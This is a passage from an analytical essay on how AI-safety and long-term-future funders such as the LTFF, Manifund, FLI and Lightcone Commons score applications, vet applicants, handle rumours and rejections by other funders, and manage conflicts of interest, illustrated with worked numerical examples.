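Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral. They thought one person's excitement was a better sign of a possible hit than mild approval from everyone.

The scoring rule does not reflect this preference. Zhang and colleagues do not give the scores in the vote, but suppose they were 5, 2 and 1.5. Despite its enthusiastic backer, the project would average 2.83, which passes a bar of 2.5 but fails the bar of 2.9 used in the summer of 2023. A project with three scores of 3 would pass both bars, even though no voter was enthusiastic about it.

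A higher bar makes it harder for one enthusiastic manager to get a project funded. If one manager gives the maximum score of 5 and two colleagues give the same lower score, that lower score has to exceed 0.5 when the bar is 2.0, 1.25 when it is 2.5 and 1.85 when it is 2.9. An additional low score can also lead to rejection. A 5 and a 0 average 2.5, which clears a bar of 2.0, but a second 0 brings the average down to 1.67. If the LTFF really favoured projects with one strong backer, its managers must have used discretion, perhaps by scoring a little higher when a colleague was excited or by not scoring at all.

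Whether they were right to do so depends on what a 5 means. If each point on the scale stands for a doubling of value, scores of 5, 2 and 1.5 correspond to values of 32, 4 and about 2.8, which average about 13, while three scores of 3 average only 8. The split project would then have a much higher expected value, and averaging the raw scores would undervalue it. But the LTFF's managers were mostly scoring how likely a grant was to pass the bar, so a manager could give a 5 to a project that they were certain was worth funding but expected to achieve only a modest result. The other managers would need to ask how large a success an enthusiast had in mind before giving way.

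### Why high scores overstate quality

An evaluator who is enthusiastic about an application may be wrong, and overestimates are concentrated among the highest scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the options with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. An application can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and applications at the top of a ranking have usually been overrated to some degree.

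Suppose that the true quality of applications averages 1 on the LTFF's scale, that quality and evaluators' errors both follow bell curves, and that the errors are spread as widely as the quality. Half of the variation in scores then comes from error. An evaluator who gives a 3 should assume that half of its distance from the average is error too:

expected quality = 1 + ½ × (3 − 1) = 2

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives a similar formula for scientific papers, to show how much a high citation count overstates a paper's worth. The multiplier is the share of the variation that reflects real differences, so better evaluators' scores need a smaller correction. With the numbers above, a single evaluator would have to give a 4 for the fund to expect a true quality of 2.5.

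If every score were equally unreliable, the correction would pull all the scores towards the average in the same proportion. The ranking would stay the same, so no decisions would change. The correction would matter only when the fund told donors how good its grants were.

But a score from one person is less reliable than an average of three. If three evaluators make independent errors, some of the errors cancel out, and three quarters of the variation in their average reflects real differences in quality. Their average of 2.83 implies an expected quality of about 2.4, while a 3 from a single evaluator implies only 2.0. A fund with a bar of 2.9 would accept the project with the lower expected quality and reject the other. In practice, evaluators who have read the same assessment will share some of its mistakes. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the 2.83 implies about 2.1, which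 is still slightly better. A fund could fix this by requiring a higher score when only one person has scored the application.

The same logic implies a larger discount for applicants whom nobody at the fund knows. If the variance of the error is twice as large for a stranger, a score of 3 implies an expected quality of only about 1.7. A fund that corrected for this would send even more money to people its managers already knew. A good reason to hold back from this correction is that the stranger's true quality is more uncertain, so she also has a better chance of turning out to be excellent. A small first grant would help the fund find out, and the fund could renew it only if the work was good.

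### Letting one person decide

Manifund lets individual regrantors make grants without anyone else's agreement, rather than averaging scores. Each regrantor had a budget of at least $100,000 in 2025. Manifund checks that a grant is eligible and can veto it, but it strongly defers to the regrantor. Manifund (2025) argues that people who are directly responsible for a grant will take more risks, and that solo decisions avoid the problems of review by committee.

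Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A larger budget lowers the funding bar. An expert with a small budget can stop after the two or three best projects she knows of, while a large fund has to go much further down its list. The argument assumes that the expert's best projects are not already on the large fund's list.

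The drawback is that a project needs only one supporter, so its chances depend on the most favourable opinion of it. In an example by Smith and Winkler, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and the estimate of each has an error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The result is the same if three regrantors estimate the value of one worthless project, and the most optimistic of them may well fund it. Averaging their estimates would remove this bias.

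A regrantor's mistake costs only what that regrantor chose to give, and many of these grants are small. Larger sums have often come from several regrantors, as with the $365,000 given to Forethought. But according to Manifund's list of grants, Joel Becker alone gave $150,000 in April 2026 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney.

Manifund defends its model by pointing to its successes. In October 2023 Becker gave Robert Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. In July 2023 two regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who studied the inner workings of AI models and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

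Manifund picked these cases because they turned out well, so they can't show how often its regrantors succeed. They are also weak evidence that a committee would have missed these people. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF had already approved $10,840 for a workshop Long was organising and $50,000 for Bloom's research.

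## Checking an applicant's competence, record and integrity

A score's reliability depends on the information behind it, and the LTFF's managers had about three hours per application to collect that information. In a few hours an evaluator can read the applicant's past work, ask what earlier grants produced, call a referee, consult an outside expert or ask how the applicant treats colleagues, but there is rarely time to do all of these.

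### Past work and earlier grants

An evaluator who knows the field can read one of our researcher's papers in about an hour and tell whether she chooses sensible experiments and admits when they fail. But if she had five co-authors, the paper won't show how much of the work was hers.

A newcomer may have no relevant work to read. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for a test of whether AI models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He had worked on communications and on bringing people into AI safety, but this was his first technical project in the field. A fund that required a technical record would have rejected him, even though only $1,500 was at risk. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting paper and benchmark were later published.

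If the applicant has had a grant before, the evaluator can compare what she promised with what she produced. This takes perhaps half an hour and catches people who take money and deliver little. It's much harder to tell whether the results mattered. The LTFF had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team published research on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable patterns inside a language model. Zhang counted this work and similar work at Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior technical researcher who read a draft of Zhang's write-up strongly disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic's evidence was good enough for others to build on. Zhang was not fully convinced but admitted he lacked the expertise to settle the question.

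Counting outputs can also make a good grantee look bad. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had released a single long video after about a year without a new one. The LTFF still gave him $121,575 for another year because his earlier videos were very good and typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views. The managers found his other work harder to judge because some of it was private advice to researchers.

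### References and outside experts

A reference call takes about half an hour, plus days of waiting for a reply. A referee can tell the evaluator whether the applicant finishes things and which part of a joint paper was hers. But applicants choose their referees, and few people will criticise a friend to a funder. It helps to ask questions that general praise can't answer, such as how the applicant compares with the referee's other students. The evaluator can also call a former colleague the applicant did not list, but should ask the applicant first, because her employer may not know she is thinking of leaving.

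Outside experts are most useful when the evaluator can't judge the work at all. In 2023 or early 2024, the LTFF considered an applicant who wanted to look for security weaknesses in new biotechnology, propose solutions and persuade the relevant people to act on them. The applicant first asked for a year's stipend, but found other money for most of the year while the fund was deciding and then asked only for the remaining $17,000.

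Zhang, the main evaluator, asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both liked the approach and thought the applicant was well suited to it. They also noted the applicant's unusually strong security mindset, roughly the habit of viewing a system as an attacker would. Zhang concluded that this might have been the LTFF's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least one of the top three.

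He was still uneasy. He had deferred to his advisers more than he wanted to about the value of the work and whether it was worth its risks. He thought those risks were significant even if the applicant did the work well, presumably because a good list of weaknesses would also help an attacker.

I would expect biosecurity researchers to be good judges of whether such a project is technically sound.

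They are less able to judge whether it is the best use of a fund's money, because they don't see the other applications and may share the applicant's enthusiasm for the subject.

A second opinion also adds less when the second expert is responding to the first. Suppose each expert has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious danger. If they judge independently, both will miss it one time in 25. If the second adopts the first one's view half the time, both will miss it about one time in eight. An evaluator can avoid this by getting both opinions before sharing either. With hazardous research, though, consulting another expert means one more person knows about the weakness.

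Refusing the $17,000 would probably not have stopped the project, because someone else was already paying for most of the year. The LTFF's money therefore added less risk than the project as a whole carried, and also less benefit.

### Screening for harm

A bad grant can leave the world worse off than no grant, whereas an investor who backs a bad company loses at most the investment. The Long-Term Future Fund promised in 2023 to refuse any project it expected to do net harm, however much money the fund had. Its managers were less sure they could always recognise such a project. When people on the forum LessWrong asked for assurances that the fund would not support harmful work, several managers replied that they could not give strong ones.

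Research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. The LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their research on steering language models, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity as it runs, into academic papers. Better steering could make models more profitable and so speed up their development. Zhang guessed that the fund was right to pay, but he said the managers often found such cases difficult. The researchers had already put their main findings online, so AI developers probably learned little from the grant that they could not already have read. An evaluator can ask of any project what it would add to what developers already know.

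Other projects create information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. The evaluator needs to know who will see the results and who can stop their publication. Zhang would normally have been very concerned about anyone researching threats independently, but the biosecurity applicant was well connected. He also thought the applicant could work discreetly on a grant, whereas academics are under pressure to publish.

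The ARM Fund also tries to avoid funding people who might commit academic fraud or make it hard for others to disagree openly. A funder can ask for the code and data behind one important result in a few minutes, although rerunning the experiment may take days. A refusal is only weak evidence of fraud, because the data may belong to an employer. The ARM Fund's due diligence after approval mainly covers matters outside its managers' expertise, such as charity law, and almost all applications pass, so the managers can't rely on it to catch a dishonest researcher.

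### Rumours and complaints about conduct

Mistreatment of colleagues rarely shows up in an application, so funders often hear of it through rumours. Zhang wrote in 2023 that his opinion of a borderline applicant would be lowered by signs of deceit or reckless solo action, or by rumours too minor for effective altruism's community health team to investigate.

A rumour is evidence, but it can be weaker than it feels. Suppose 5% of applicants have seriously mistreated someone, and a funder hears rumours of mistreatment about 40% of them and 4% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, the funder will hear rumours about 20 who are guilty and 38 who are innocent. A rumour therefore raises the chance of guilt from 5% to about 34%. That is a good reason to investigate, but the applicant is still more likely to be innocent.

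The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) can do some of this investigating. According to CEA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the team listens to people with complaints, talks to those they complain about and sometimes warns other organisations. It also advises on decisions with a large downside risk, such as projects that involve children. An EA Funds manager has written that the team rarely commented on grants, but might advise against paying someone to organise in-person groups because several people had felt uncomfortable around that person.

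Over twelve months around 2021, the team handled 19 cases of possible harm between people, three of which involved a funder. One funder had heard a vague report of misconduct. The team traced the report to its source, found the problem was less serious than it had sounded, and told the funder with the source's permission.

Sources often do not give permission to share what they report. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets people who complain decide how widely their information may be shared, except in cases of serious danger or legal duty. The team warns them that strict confidentiality may leave it unable to act, because acting could reveal to the accused person who had complained.

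A funder in that position can sometimes attach conditions to a grant. In 2022 a member of the team knew of confidential complaints about an organisation that was helping to launch a project. She had no concerns about the three people who would run the project, so she did not advise EA Funds to reject it, but she asked for a written contract setting out everyone's roles. EA Funds paid the project's own company directly.

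Critics object to the team advising funders at all. It hears mostly bad things about people, so its picture of an applicant may be skewed, and people who depend on grants may be afraid to ask it for help. The merger that Parikh and colleagues announced strengthens this worry, since it put the team and EA Funds in one organisation. One grantmaker defended the arrangement, arguing that funding is one of the community's few ways to enforce basic decency. That is a good argument for passing on serious, well-supported complaints, but not general impressions.

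Nobody has a right to a grant, so a funder doesn't need a court's standard of proof. It should still look for a first-hand account, since three people repeating one story count as one source. If the person who complained agrees, the funder should tell the applicant what the complaint is and hear the reply before deciding. The community health team has sometimes changed its view a lot after hearing the other side. When the applicant can't be told, the response should fit the risk. For example, the team may recommend against someone as a community organiser but usually doesn't object to their doing research. Fairness is especially important in a field where the same few people evaluate for several funders, because one untested story could cut an applicant off from every source of small grants.

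### The letter to Nya Dagbladet

Even good checks come too late if the funder has already promised the money. In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and nuclear weapons, promised $100,000 to a foundation that the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet was setting up. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and one of three people on its grants team, signed the letter of intent that FLI sent to the newspaper.

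Expo, a Swedish anti-racist organisation that investigates the far right, describes the newspaper as pro-Nazi. In 2020 its editor-in-chief marked International Holocaust Remembrance Day with an editorial disputing that six million Jews were killed. Before the 2022 election, another editor urged readers to vote for the neo-Nazi Nordic Resistance Movement.

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), its first screening classed the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment. FLI attributed this to the newspaper playing down its extremism, and to people now using political labels so carelessly that many accusations deserve doubt. The second reason is a poor excuse, because anyone who doubts a label can read what the newspaper has published.

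A quick look at the newspaper could still have missed the problem. In *FLI alleged to have offered funding to far right foundation* (2023), a discussion on the EA Forum, one reader scanned the front page on two days and found conspiracy theories about COVID-19 but no Holocaust denial. Another reader linked to the newspaper's archive page on the Holocaust and to the 2020 editorial. Searching the archive for a few obvious topics would have taken minutes, even with machine translation. Relying on other funders' decisions could not have replaced that search, because the newspaper had received about $30,000 in Swedish public grants in 2021.

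FLI says it discovered the problem itself in November 2022, when further due diligence showed that the newspaper endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI rejected the proposal and paid nothing. The date of the rejection comes from FLI's own account, but neither Expo nor VICE World News contradicts it.

The public found out because the new foundation had told the county authorities about the promised grant, to show that it would have enough money, and had given them the letter. The letter became a public record, and Expo obtained it and contacted Tegmark in mid-December. He replied that FLI had approved no grants in Scandinavia, and stopped answering when Expo showed him the letter. FLI later explained that his mother had died on the day Expo first wrote. Expo published its report on 13 January 2023, and Tegmark then told VICE World News that the initial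 vetting had failed.

The fourth of FLI's seven steps was to send applicants a letter saying that it intended to fund them, and the fifth was further due diligence. FLI considered the letter non-binding, but the foundation had already used it in dealing with a public authority. The ARM Fund does these two steps in the opposite order, so an applicant who fails its due diligence has no letter to show anyone.

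FLI said it would seek more information about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history before moving an application forward. It also promised more internal review and, in some cases, external review. An outside reviewer would have been useful in this case because Tegmark's brother had written for the newspaper. FLI says he was unpaid and would not have profited from the grant. A simpler remedy would have been to finish due diligence before sending such letters, but FLI did not commit to that.

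### How much checking a grant can bear

The LTFF gave out about $3,400 per hour of work in the year to March 2023, based on Habryka's estimate of its working hours. At that rate, Clymer's $1,500 would get less than half an hour of work, a $5,000 grant about an hour and a half, and the $17,000 biosecurity grant five hours. In the ten hours it would take to investigate a $5,000 grant more thoroughly, the fund would normally have given out $34,000.

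A check is worth making when:

chance that it prevents a bad grant × loss prevented > hours spent × value of an hour

Suppose an evaluator's hour is worth $100, so that ten hours cost $1,000.

| Grant | Loss if it goes wrong | Chance of preventing the loss needed to justify ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000, merely wasted | $5,000 | 20% |
| $50,000, merely wasted | $50,000 | 2% |
| $5,000, with serious harm | $500,000 | 0.2% |

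At $100 an hour, ten hours of checking the harmless $5,000 grant would have to prevent a wasted grant one time in five to be worth the cost. That is unlikely, because the evaluator will usually learn most of what they can in the first hour or two. A single hour would have to prevent waste only one time in 50. The figure for serious harm is a guess, but even if it is ten times too high, the dangerous $5,000 grant deserves as much checking as a harmless $50,000 one.

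*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises grants that are fast and "tolerant of failure". That tolerance is sensible when failure means wasted money, but a fund should not extend it to serious harm.

For a harmless grant of up to about $10,000, the evaluator can reasonably spend an hour or two reading one piece of the applicant's past work and confirming whatever the grant depends on, such as a conference invitation. For larger grants, the evaluator should also call a reference, check the results of the applicant's earlier grants, and consult an expert if the field is unfamiliar. If the project could spread dangerous information, speed up AI progress or give someone power over vulnerable people, the fund should consult an expert and check the applicant's conduct before promising any money, whatever the grant's size.

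## Applicants whom other funders have rejected

A fund can check an applicant carefully and still miss something that another funder already knows. Suppose several people in the field have mentioned our researcher's project, but nobody has funded it. She may have only just started looking for money, or she may have applied to three funders that each found a problem her application doesn't mention.

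Small funds face adverse selection because projects that well-informed funders like get funded and stop applying, while the others keep looking. In August 2023, several new funders and rich donors were starting to choose their own grants. Linch Zhang (2023) welcomed them in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, but warned that if a project they heard of through the usual effective altruism channels still had no money, there was a fair chance that the LTFF or another funder had examined and rejected it. This was less likely for projects they heard of through very private networks.

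### What the first funder knew

A later funder usually can't look up why an earlier one rejected an applicant. Zhang explains that some of the LTFF's reasons were based on private information, and that writing up rejections takes time and can look like bullying. Promising people might not apply if they feared public criticism. He also worried that other funders would treat the LTFF's subjective opinions as settled and repeat them. Other funders often didn't think to ask the LTFF for its reasons.

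Zhang described nine kinds of case, altering some details and merging some examples to protect the applicants. One academic described their proposal as a new line of research, in a subject that none of the LTFF's managers knew. Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him that such research was common there. Another applicant sounded clever and had a promising plan, but had produced nothing with an earlier LTFF research grant, not even a negative result, and had not explained why. A third wanted to work in a sensitive field. Zhang asked a funder that had already rejected the project, and heard about serious problems with the leader's professional competence. Someone who read only the three applications would probably have missed these problems.

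Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them, and the donors could pay sooner. The manager found that the LTFF had already rejected several of these projects, and doubted that some of the others would have met its bar. The donors would have learned of their mistake if they had sent the fund a short email.

Zhang once had minor concerns about an applicant's history and tried to investigate, but soon learned that another funder had already paid for the project, apparently without making the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He could find this out only because the project had been funded. When every funder refuses an applicant, the project usually doesn't happen, and nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake.

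Only the LTFF's view of these applicants is available, and Zhang picked the cases partly because they involved possible harm. He says most rejected projects simply didn't look worth their cost. The cases are good evidence of what a later funder can miss, but not of how often this happens.

### How much a rejection should count

Suppose 30% of projects are good, and each funder rejects 30% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. With 1,000 projects, the numbers are:

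| Projects | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Approved by the first funder | 210 | 140 | 60% |
| Rejected by the first funder | 90 | 560 | 14% |
| Rejected by the first, approved by the second | 63 | 112 | 36% |
| Rejected by both | 27 | 448 | 6% |

One rejection lowers the chance that a project is good from 30% to about 14%, and a second lowers it to about 6%. The second funder is as skilled as the first, but only 36% of the rejected projects it funds are good, compared with 60% of the first funder's grants.

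A funder should lower its estimate of the chance that a project is good even if nobody mentions a rejection. If four in five of these projects have already applied to the first funder, about 18% of those still without money are good.

The 6% figure assumes that the second funder judged the projects independently. If it copied the first funder's decisions, it rejected the same 650 projects, and 14% of them are good. A third funder who mistook the copied rejections for independent ones would put the chance that a project is good at 6% instead of 14%. This mistake is easy to make in AI safety, where the same person may evaluate for several funders. Before counting two rejections as separate evidence, a funder should find out whether different people made them.

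Funders also reject projects for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, Linch Zhang (2024) notes that most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that many kept to narrow, established research areas or avoided anything that might bring bad publicity. Zhang was raising money for the LTFF, but applicants can easily check a funder's minimum grant size. In the comments on his post, Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy would hesitate for such reasons to fund campaigns to pause AI development or research on whether digital minds could be sentient.

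Suppose the first funder turns away half of all applications on grounds like these, whatever their quality, and judges the other half as before. A rejection then lowers the chance that a project is good from 30% to only about 24%. If a later funder learns the reason for the rejection, it can put the chance at 30% for a project that was out of scope and 14% for one that the first funder judged on its merits. The date can matter too, because an application that missed the LTFF's bar of 2.9 in August 2023 might have passed easily a year earlier.

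### Bad grants and missed successes

Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Zhang that the examples had made him somewhat more inclined to consult the LTFF, but he doubted that Manifund should spend much effort on adverse selection. He thought funders of work on the long-term future were like early investors in startups, who can accept 99 failures as long as they don't miss the one company that grows a thousandfold. A university, he said, wants to admit few weak students, because much of what it offers each student depends on the quality of the others.

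Chen's own experience supported this. He said Manifold, the prediction market company he helped start, looked "pretty sketchy" when it first sought grants. Y Combinator, a startup programme, turned it down, but the blogger Scott Alexander funded it through his own grants programme. Chen conceded that a high average quality might help a funder raise money, and that impact is much harder to measure than a startup's financial results.

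Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that some grants do harm. A funder might pay a combative and unconvincing person to represent the field in public, or support someone with poor judgement about when to release dangerous information.

Chen accepted the point but thought its importance depended on how large the harms were. He imagined two sets of 100 projects. In one, a single project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest achieve almost nothing, so funding all of them gains 600. In the other, two projects are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding all of them loses 1,000. His intuition was that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, which is closer to the first set.

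Even the first set of figures is a good argument for some checking. A check that stopped three of the four harmful projects would raise the gain from 600 to 900. If it also rejected the best project a quarter of the time, the expected gain would be 650, which is still more than with no check. Chen's figures also leave out the cost of the grants. Funding all 100 projects gains 6 per grant, but a fund that removed the four harmful ones and chose at random from the rest would gain about 10 per grant, so even this crude filter would help a fund that is short of money.

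Chen is more persuasive about odd-looking ideas. He believes the best projects often don't look especially good at the start. If funders reject future successes as often as failures, a rejection doesn't help predict whether a project will be one of the rare successes. A later funder should therefore give little weight to a rejection based on the idea's strangeness, and much more to one based on faked data.

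### Several funders, several chances

With the rejection rates above, a single funder approves 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If each project applies to five such funders that decide independently, 99.8% of good projects and 67% of bad ones will get at least one approval. Each extra funder gives a good project another chance to be approved, but also makes it more likely that someone will misjudge a bad one.

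This second effect is called the unilateralist's curse, and it also makes the solo decisions of Manifund's regrantors risky. If the bad projects only waste money, funders in a rich field might accept the waste to save the good projects. They should be much less willing to accept it when a project could spread a method for causing serious harm.

Close coordination, however, can leave more good projects unfunded. If all five funders adopted one funder's decisions, they would approve only 20% of the bad projects, but 30% of the good ones would get nothing. Zhang raises both dangers and isn't sure how to balance them. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz expects many new donors to give through large regranting organisations, which he thinks worry about adverse selection and make correlated mistakes.

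A reasonable compromise is for funders to share evidence of possible harm widely but judge for themselves how promising a project is. Michael Dickens, another commenter on Zhang's post, added that a newcomer can learn a lot from other funders' decisions if most of them investigate for themselves, but should do its own checking if most of them copy one another.

### Asking applicants and other funders

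The easiest remedy is to ask the applicant. One commenter suggested that application forms should ask about earlier rejections for the same project. Another believed that the LTFF's form already asked about applications to Open Philanthropy, and that people had little to gain by hiding them in such a small community. Zhang liked the idea of a standard list of funders, although someone would have to decide which to include. The LTFF would learn very little from a rejection by the US National Science Foundation, for instance.

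The question takes a minute to answer, and it lets our researcher explain that another fund doesn't make grants as small as $50,000. But she can't explain a rejection if the funder gave her no reason, and the LTFF usually didn't give detailed reasons in cases like Zhang's.

Scott Alexander suggested a private chat channel where funders could ask one another about an applicant. Zhang replied that the LTFF was working on something similar and hoped to include Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and perhaps some European groups. It would mostly leave out academic funders, governments and individual rich donors, among them the people who had wrongly assumed that the LTFF would approve a project.

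Parikh added that the LTFF and one Open Philanthropy team had shared information semi-systematically for about a year, but that data protection made this hard for most applications. Under British and European law, an organisation generally needs a legal basis, such as consent, to pass on personal information. An applicant who let the LTFF share her project plan had not clearly agreed to let funders exchange rumours about her. People can also request the information an organisation holds about them, with some exceptions, so an applicant may eventually read a candid note about herself.

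Consultation also takes time. Chen said that Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on only two of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because he didn't want to bother them. He thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. A funder that works in rounds can send other funders one list of 40 names and ask for any serious concerns, but a funder that accepts applications all year has to ask about each applicant separately. If each question takes ten minutes to answer, 40 questions take nearly seven hours. A funder that asks several others also has to wait for the slowest reply, or set a deadline and risk missing a late warning.

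### What funders should tell each other

A commenter called Yellow made the best objection to private channels, which is that a criticism too subjective, sensitive or unfair to publish can still do harm when funders share it privately. The applicant may never learn of a private criticism and so have no chance to answer it. Yellow thought funders should publicly report serious misconduct such as plagiarism, and let one another make their own decisions about most other things. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders sharing anything they would not also tell the applicant.

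Zhang replied with his own view of what one funder should tell another:

| Information about an applicant | Would Zhang share it? |
|---|---|
| The proposal fell below the fund's bar | No |
| Earlier public work was poor, in a field the other funder should know | No |
| A fact given in confidence, such as a family tragedy that stopped a project | No |
| The applicant had an earlier grant | Yes, unless the fund promised anonymity |
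| The fund's opinion of earlier work that isn't public | Yes |
| Evidence about the applicant's character | Yes, if the source agrees |
| The fund's own conclusion about character, when it can't pass on the evidence | Yes |
| An expert's opinion, in a field the other funder doesn't know | Yes |

Zhang mostly wants to share what a second funder could not easily find out. The second funder can read the proposal and any published papers, and its judgement is more useful if it hasn't heard the first funder's verdict. But it can't read an unpublished report or tell whether publication in a particular journal is impressive. Zhang also doubts that other funders always have the time or skill to find an application's flaws, and he suspects that some of his own grants will turn out to have the same flaws.

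His rule on conclusions about character is the hardest to defend. The second funder receives a judgement without the evidence for it, and the applicant can't reply to an accusation that nobody describes. The first funder could reduce these risks by saying how directly its source knew the facts and whether the applicant had been able to respond. Alternatively, it could say only that it has a concern the second funder should investigate.

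A funder that scores an application before asking other funders about it can use their information and still keep its own first opinion. If it asks first, the evaluator may read the whole application looking for the flaw another funder mentioned.

Chen proposed a more open arrangement, in which only funders could post but anyone could read. He would have been happy to share his opinions publicly, including with the applicant, 97% of the time. Dawn Drescher, who co-founded a platform for funding and evaluating AI safety projects in public, argued that openness can help a rejected applicant. She had heard of funders who assumed something was wrong with any project in the LTFF's field that the LTFF hadn't funded. A public note that the fund had simply failed to find an expert to assess the project would correct that impression.

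Some funders already pass on favourable opinions. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund published recommendations for funding beyond what Tallinn was providing, to help the organisations find other donors. A place on that list means at least one recommender saw a good use for more money. The LTFF's managers said in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they might send promising applications to TAIF, with the applicant's permission, even after deciding not to fund them.

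### Lightcone Commons as a shared pool

If funders look at the same applications at the same time, none of them has to choose from what the others have left. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, tries to make this possible. It imported recent applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the LTFF, including almost all the recent LTFF applications whose applicants had given permission. Any funder on the platform can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money.

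It divides the money using the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund developed. The S stands for "simulation", because funders can simulate the results of trusting different evaluators. Evaluators rank projects by how much good the next dollar would do, given how much each project already has. The first $30,000 might pay for our researcher's main experiment and the next $20,000 for a less important follow-up, so an evaluator might rank another project between the two. Funders can follow the evaluators' rankings or choose projects themselves.

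When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder is giving away $3 million and would pay for the first $40,000 of a researcher's work, while another is giving away $1 million and would pay for all $50,000. They split the first $40,000 three to one, paying $30,000 and $10,000, and the second funder pays the last $10,000 alone. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used the S-process with two large donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes. SFF lists grants of $37,000 and $166,000 from the two donors for technical research by the Agent Foundations Field Network.

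Splitting costs addresses another reason good projects go unfunded. Lightcone Commons explains on its website that each donor would prefer someone else to pay, so that it can save its own money for projects only it likes. A well-known project may therefore go unfunded because several donors are waiting for one another, even though none has refused it.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative contributions in *Lightcone Commons* add up to about $24 million:

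| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3M and $2M |
| LTFF | about $2M |
| ARM Fund | about $2M |
| Two smaller donors | about $300,000 together |

Applications for the round closed on 23 August 2026. By mid-November the funders had decided on their grants, and Lightcone Commons had published a report on them. A list of grants isn't enough to show whether the pool chose better than separate funders would have, because that also depends on what happened to the projects it didn't fund.

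Other small funds are starting to use the same pool. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, anyone who applies to that fund, which is sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, also enters the standard round. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) planned to use a fund for research on AI systems that accept correction to make very small grants through the platform.

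One person's mistake can still spread through a pool. Lightcone's staff read every application first and give it between one and five stars. Evaluators may ignore any application, so a promising project with a low rating might get no further attention. SFF, by contrast, expected every recommender to look at least briefly at every application in the round. A later funder therefore needs to know whether a project that got no money from Lightcone Commons had many careful readers or almost none. The platform could reduce the problem by hiding the stars until an evaluator has recorded a first opinion.

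The pool doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse either. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make, although they can publish objections on the platform while there is still time to reconsider. People called direct grantors can also pay a project immediately from a budget a funder has given them. If a direct grantor gives our researcher $10,000 and she then wins $50,000 in the next round, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget. If she wins nothing, the grantor may get nothing back. This discourages reckless grants, but it also discourages grants to people whom only one expert believes in. Habryka tries to offset the second effect by encouraging funders to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices later prove valuable, and to refund part of a grant that narrowly missed an award.

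Applicants give up some privacy in return for reaching many funders at once. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor can see an application, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. Any of them may show it to outside referees or reveal publicly that the person applied. Applicants can leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it. In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to read earlier comments on returning organisations, if the writers made them widely visible. Evaluators have no setting for sharing a written evaluation with the applicant, so an organisation may apply again without knowing which criticism it needs to answer.

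## Conflicts of interest between evaluators and applicants

The person who knows an applicant's work best is often a friend, housemate or former colleague. This is common in AI safety because evaluators and applicants come from the same few organisations. EA Funds has listed fund managers who worked at METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models for dangerous abilities, and at the Center for AI Policy, LessWrong and a Cambridge University safety lab. Our researcher, with her method for detecting deception, could easily be a former colleague of one of these managers or be competing with one for funding.

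When a fund manager has a tie to an applicant, the fund can remove the manager from the evaluation, disclose the tie to donors, or gather enough other evidence that the tie matters less. Between 2019 and 2021, the LTFF changed its view on which of these to rely on.

### From spreadsheet comments to written rules

In 2019 the LTFF had no detailed conflict-of-interest policy. Managers voted in a shared spreadsheet, and anyone with a tie to an applicant described it in a comment on the applicant's row. The other managers then decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. One manager told donors that year that the others had always agreed with the person's own view on whether to withdraw. Any manager could veto a grant that seemed to depend on the word of one colleague with a conflict.

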